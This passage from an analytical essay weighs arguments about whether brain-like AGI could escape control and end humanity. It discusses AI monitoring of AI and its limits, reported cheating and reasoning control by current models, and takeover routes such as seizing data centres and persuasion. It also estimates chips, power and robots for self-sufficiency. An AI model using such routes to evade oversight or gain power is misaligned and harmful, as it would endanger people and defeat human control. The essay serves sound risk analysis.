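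It does less to address the third problem. Like a reward based on a system's thoughts, a detector could stop working as the system's concepts changed, and developers would need fresh examples of cheating, caught by some other means, to update it. A cheating detector also might not detect a system that followed every rule only because it was waiting for a better opportunity.

### Using AI to supervise AI

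People can't read everything that thousands of fast agents do, so developers increasingly use AI to check AI. The usual hope is that a weaker but trustworthy system can supervise a stronger one, then help produce a trustworthy version of it, which can supervise the next. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes doubts that this chain could start. He considers the LLMs of 2025 trustworthy enough but not competent enough to make a big difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy.

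He also thinks that supervising a stronger system could change the supervisor's own goals. To judge a system that has come up with new ideas and options, the supervisor must learn them too. If learning them shifted the stronger system's goals, it might also shift the supervisor's.

Spot checks may also be impractical. Suppose a stronger system has spent six months planning a new company. The supervisor is slower, so it checks only one decision in every 1,000. But each decision depends on what the stronger system has learned about customers, suppliers and staff, and the supervisor knows none of it. Byrnes thinks checking one decision properly would be hardly any easier than redoing the whole project up to that point.

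OpenAI's 2025 study *CoT Monitoring* gives some grounds for optimism. It reports that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and effectively monitor it for cheating on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at actions and output. The stronger model's reasoning was in ordinary language, which gave GPT-4o some of the background that Byrnes says a supervisor would lack.

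How well this carries over to a stronger system depends on whether its reasoning stays readable and honest. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for it didn't exist yet. A brain-like AGI might do most of its thinking without words, as people often do.

Byrnes's point about spot checks is also stronger for some purposes than for others. A financial auditor can't judge whether a company's strategy is wise without learning a lot about the business, but can often tell that money has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Similarly, a supervisor might notice that a system had used an unauthorized account without understanding its plans for the company. Such checks would catch a clumsy attempt to escape control, but would be less useful against harm done entirely through decisions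 the system was allowed to make.

### Learning badly before learning well

One of Byrnes's readers hoped that brain-like systems would learn poorly at first, so that their faults would appear while they were still too weak to do much damage. The reader also hoped that seeing a machine learn for itself would make people take the danger seriously. An AI's first attempts at deception might be easy to see through, as children's first lies usually are.

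User reports about current agents are roughly what we would expect if this view were right. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. An LLM rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who complain in public aren't a fair sample of users. Still, most of the reported faults came to light without doing much harm, and developers have had plenty of warnings to learn from.

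Byrnes doesn't believe that the lack of a weak, scheming AI to experiment on is holding up his work on making AGI trustworthy. If he had such a system, he would know that it had a bad goal, but he would still need a reward function that produced a good one. Developers who noticed the fault might only train the system to stop showing it, as Google did by accident. The traffic experiment suggests that a fault can also be absent from weak systems and appear only when they become more capable.

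His reply may underrate experiments. Engineers often learn how to fix a machine by experimenting on a broken one, and researchers could likewise try many reward functions on a weak system with bad goals to see which ones changed its goals as well as its behaviour. The value of those experiments would depend on how long systems stayed weak. Byrnes expects training to take about two weeks, so a team could retrain a system about 130 times if this stage lasted five years, but only twice if it lasted five weeks.

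## Whether such a system could end humanity

The last premise of the extinction argument is that a brain-like AGI could kill or permanently displace humanity if it became superintelligent, gave no weight to human survival and escaped correction. According to this premise, it could do so even though it would at first depend on chips, power stations and factories that people own and run.

### Extinction and permanent loss of control

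Displacing humanity would be easier than killing everyone, because people are numerous and live almost everywhere. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which studies national security, argues that extinction would be much harder to cause than popular fiction suggests. But if a system in permanent control kept converting land and energy to its own uses, people might die out over centuries without the system ever trying to kill them.

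In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' wishes, the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%, mostly from industrial growth that leaves no room for people. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, which brings expected deaths across all cases to roughly half of everyone alive. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover nearer to 50% than to 99%.

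Greenblatt thinks people might survive mainly because sparing them would take few resources. He estimates that it would probably delay the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. A very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough, and he thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have some such motive. One of his readers put that likelihood at no more than 10–15%, partly because a failure of alignment bad enough to allow a takeover probably wouldn't leave any usable concern for people.

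The extinction argument assumes that the system has no concern for people. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. So permanent loss of control probably leads to extinction if the system has no concern for people at all, but if it has even a little, people might survive without ever regaining control.

### What a machine would need to control

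Hawkins argues that a machine could prevent people from stopping it only if it controlled "the vast majority of the world’s communications, production, and transportation". He considers whether it could use blackmail instead, and answers that societies already guard against people doing so. For example, no single person controls the whole internet, and launching a nuclear missile takes several people.

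Byrnes replies that people have gained enormous power without anyone deciding to give it to them. Joseph Stalin won allies and had other people carry out his orders, so he didn't have to run the Soviet economy single-handed or defeat everyone else in combat. Warren Buffett built up a fortune of about $100 billion, which he can spend on any legal purpose. A machine might likewise use persuasion and money to reach a position from which people couldn't remove it.

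These examples show that a machine wouldn't need to control most of the world's production at the start. They are less useful for judging how easily it could gain that control. Stalin rose within a party that already had power, whereas an AI known to have escaped would struggle to win open support. An AI that people trusted would face much less resistance.

AIs with roughly human abilities might also be able to defeat humanity. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that they could come to outnumber people and have more resources, and could win if they worked together.

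A related objection is that killing everyone would also destroy the machine, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or make chips. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test for whether an AI population is self-sufficient: it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine raw materials, make chips and build more robots. AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they could kill everyone and survive, but they could take over earlier and continue to rely on people for physical work.

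Byrnes describes a slow way around the objection and a fast one. In the slow version, the AI first secures its position while people go on building chips and robots, perhaps for decades. They would have good commercial reasons to, since an AGI with a robot body could do almost any physical job. Eventually the machines could run the economy without human help, and by then it would be too late to remove them.

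He thinks the fast version is more likely. On this view, AGIs could survive without people after very little preparation, because the world would already have enough chips to run tens or hundreds of millions of copies. The copies would rebuild industry with whatever robots and materials were left. One of his readers expected logistics to slow a superintelligence down considerably, but conceded that a system with its own off-grid solar power could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly".

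### Chips and power

The fast version assumes that enough chips already exist. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power in January at the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each could sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could run about 60 million copies of the system at Byrnes's upper estimate for a brain (10¹⁴ operations a second). If each copy needed 10¹⁵, they could run 6 million, and at 10¹⁷ only 60,000.

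Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the total tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it would be enough to run about 180 million copies at Byrnes's figure. His assumption about chips is therefore reasonable if his low estimate of the computing needed is right, but badly wrong if the highest of these estimates is right.

Power looks like less of an obstacle for a small population. In the same January data, the chips' total demand was just over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100 equivalent. At Byrnes's figure, a million copies would need 250,000 H100 equivalents and about 170 megawatts, a fraction of the output of one large power station. Running every chip would take far more power, which only a working grid could supply. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put worldwide demand in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's.

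Chips also wear out, which limits how long the machines would have to restart production. If 10% failed each year, about 1.8 million of the original 15 million would be left after 20 years. Those could still run about 7 million copies if each needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, but only about 7,000 if each needed 10¹⁷. So a low computing requirement would also give the machines much more time.

### Robots and know-how

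In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra said AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI running probably takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track that number as it falls. Once it was down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough to keep the AI running. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far for a long time, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If the AI depends on material from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that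 its robots can't.

Cotra and Lee also disagreed about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software. She mentioned an advance in general-purpose robotics at Google DeepMind the year before, with videos of robots coping with slight disturbances. She said she would push back her forecast if that technology stopped improving. She also thinks it matters that developers have begun training robots through imitation and reinforcement learning in physical settings.

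Coping with slight disturbances is much easier than working unattended for years. Lee recalled that software from the self-driving car company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. A robot with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right would finish a 50-step job without a mistake about 60% of the time. At 99.99%, it would do so about 99.5% of the time. But a superintelligence would presumably have excellent software. Byrnes points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and expects an AGI to do at least as well.

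Lee's stronger points are about the hardware. Robot hands are much less sensitive than human ones, and a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't economical however well it moves. Human bodies can work for decades and repair themselves. Cotra thought makers were producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they started at 10,000 a year and doubled production annually, they would make about 20 million in 11 years. That fits her forecast only if the older robots still work.

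Lee also asked how long it would take to restart chip production if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take decades, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could rediscover the rest by experiment. Assuming superhuman ability favours her position, though experiments with physical equipment still take time.

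She also suggested that a superintelligence might not need ordinary robots if it invented tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agreed that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find some such route, but thought it could take decades to develop.

The 2026 evidence makes the slow version more plausible than the fast one. The chips may already exist, but nobody has shown that robots could maintain them, and tens of millions of people still do work that the machines would need. In the slow version, the AI could take control before solving these problems and leave people doing the work for as long as it needed them.

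### One dominant system or many rivals

An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it could defeat or absorb all its competitors whenever it chose. Whether one system could get that far ahead depends partly on what Byrnes, following Yudkowsky and Christiano, calls "free energy", meaning unused opportunities to gain power, such as a profitable business nobody has started or an unsecured computer. The amount available depends on the AI's ability, so a situation that offers nothing to a person may offer a great deal to a superintelligence. It also depends on the AI's motives, because an AI that cares about people will reject some opportunities that an indifferent one would take.

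Christiano hopes that friendly AIs will use up these opportunities before a hostile one can. Ordinary competition already uses up some of them. Cotra says that AI companies are straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which should leave fewer chips for a newcomer to rent cheaply. One of Byrnes's readers expects that hacking and manipulation by weak AIs will make the world much messier, but will also push people to build better defences.

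Byrnes compares the unused opportunities to a pile of gunpowder as big as Mount Everest. He expects an explosion rather than a slow, controlled burn, because the jump in ability would be large and the first system to gain resources could use them to gain more. A system that held 1% of the world's computing power and doubled its share every month would hold more than half in under six months.

Making new chips couldn't produce growth like that, since Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter doubles only about every nine months. The system would have to rent or seize existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could cut the system off if they noticed in time, but if it got control of their data centres, it would gain most of the world's capacity at once.

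Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expect a long period in which AIs have some power but not enough to take over. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer the world. People could use this period to find and correct problems. Byrnes answers that a growing danger needn't produce steadily worse incidents. People who plan a coup usually wait until they expect to succeed, so a country may not see a series of feeble attempts first.

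*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers it plausible that some AIs would attack early, while still weak, because they might overestimate their chances or expect their developers to replace them soon. Such attacks would give defenders a warning. The essay presents several layers of defence as more promising than any single measure, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Good computer security wouldn't be enough by itself, because a rival with far more industry could build a far larger army.

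Byrnes makes a subtler objection to relying on defensive AI. An AI that secured every data centre on Earth against its rivals and then deleted itself would have prevented a takeover, but only because it could have carried one out. People would still have had to trust a single system completely. A reader replied that with a single system, only one has to go right, and that hundreds of systems, each able to end the world, would be worse.

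Having several powerful AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that humanity could survive, but not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments. Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic danger is that superintelligence would make dangerous technologies easier for many people to create, rather than that one system would escape control. Competition could make matters worse if the AIs were indifferent to people. Greenblatt notes that an AI in an industrial race might fall behind if it used resources to keep people alive.

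A decisive advantage is most plausible if one system becomes far more capable than everything else before anyone can copy it. It would be much less likely if several developers reached that level at about the same time and kept control of their systems. Several systems indifferent to people would be no safer than one, even if none could defeat the others.

### Regulation if training is cheap

Governments could most easily regulate AI by monitoring the large data centres that train it. Byrnes thinks this would be only slightly useful against brain-like AGI, because he expects its developers to need about ten H100 chips, less than a millionth of the world's stock. He thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. The reader who priced a human lifetime of computing at about $200,000 expected the cost to fall to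 about $30,000 in five years.

Restricting the research would be even harder. Byrnes expects the key advances to come from people who experiment with small models and publish their results and code. He notes that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

He also worries that campaigns against LLMs could backfire. Researchers working on a replacement can say they dislike LLMs too, and present their own work as the safer choice. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that it objects to increasing AI's capabilities, whichever method developers use. Another reader thought that limits on computing power might help researchers discover a better method sooner, because companies could no longer rely on building larger models.

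The case for regulation is stronger if Byrnes is wrong and the first systems need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, as Greenblatt suggested. Only large, visible projects could then train them, so rules aimed at big data centres would work for some years, until researchers made the method more efficient. Companies could use that time to test weaker systems, and governments could prepare for cheaper ones.

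Even if training such a system were cheap, running many copies of it wouldn't be, and a few companies own most of the chips it would need. Governments could require these companies to know who is using their hardware and to be able to shut it off quickly. These requirements wouldn't prevent someone from creating a dangerous AGI on ten chips, but they could slow its growth.

Byrnes supports some modest measures. He wants governments to announce that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and he thinks new liability rules might help. A group that was far ahead and kept its method secret could pause for testing, though he expects this to gain months at most. These measures would be worth having, but none would reliably stop all the tens of thousands of actors he expects.

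### Whether the argument can be tested

Many sceptics object less to any particular step than to the lack of evidence for the whole story. One example is an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They complain that the book's theory predicts disaster from future superintelligence but makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, so no result available today could count against it.

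The book cites misbehaviour by current models as evidence that AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They also point out that LLMs became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found and fixed faults. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a model's real motives. Barnett and colleagues say the same doubt could be raised about a friendly human, such as a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office.

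This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes unfriendly behaviour from a model as proof that they are right but dismisses friendly behaviour as possible deception. It applies less to Byrnes, who accepts that LLMs are mostly not plotting and says he would be surprised by a model trained by reinforcement learning alone that wasn't ruthless. But because he expects brain-like AGI to behave differently from LLMs, the good behaviour of today's LLMs can't count against his main claim. The systems that could test it don't exist yet.

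Commenters on the essay defended reasoning without direct evidence. They argued that some dangerous abilities may not appear until systems are very capable, and that critics often dismiss early versions that researchers produce in the laboratory as artificial. One commenter added that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster.

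Sceptics expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which people can correct it, but this is also a prediction about systems that nobody has built. The development of LLMs supports it for LLMs, but can't establish that a brain-like system would develop as gradually.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions. This is a good answer to people who would do nothing without proof, but it doesn't justify a high estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% needs much stronger evidence than someone who only wants more research.

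Researchers can test parts of this scenario before any superintelligence exists. They can measure how long robots work without human repair and how many people it takes to keep AI running, as Cotra proposes. They can also test whether new learning methods reach human abilities with little computing power. Testing whether a superintelligence could defeat all its rivals is much harder to do safely, because the full experiment would require building one.
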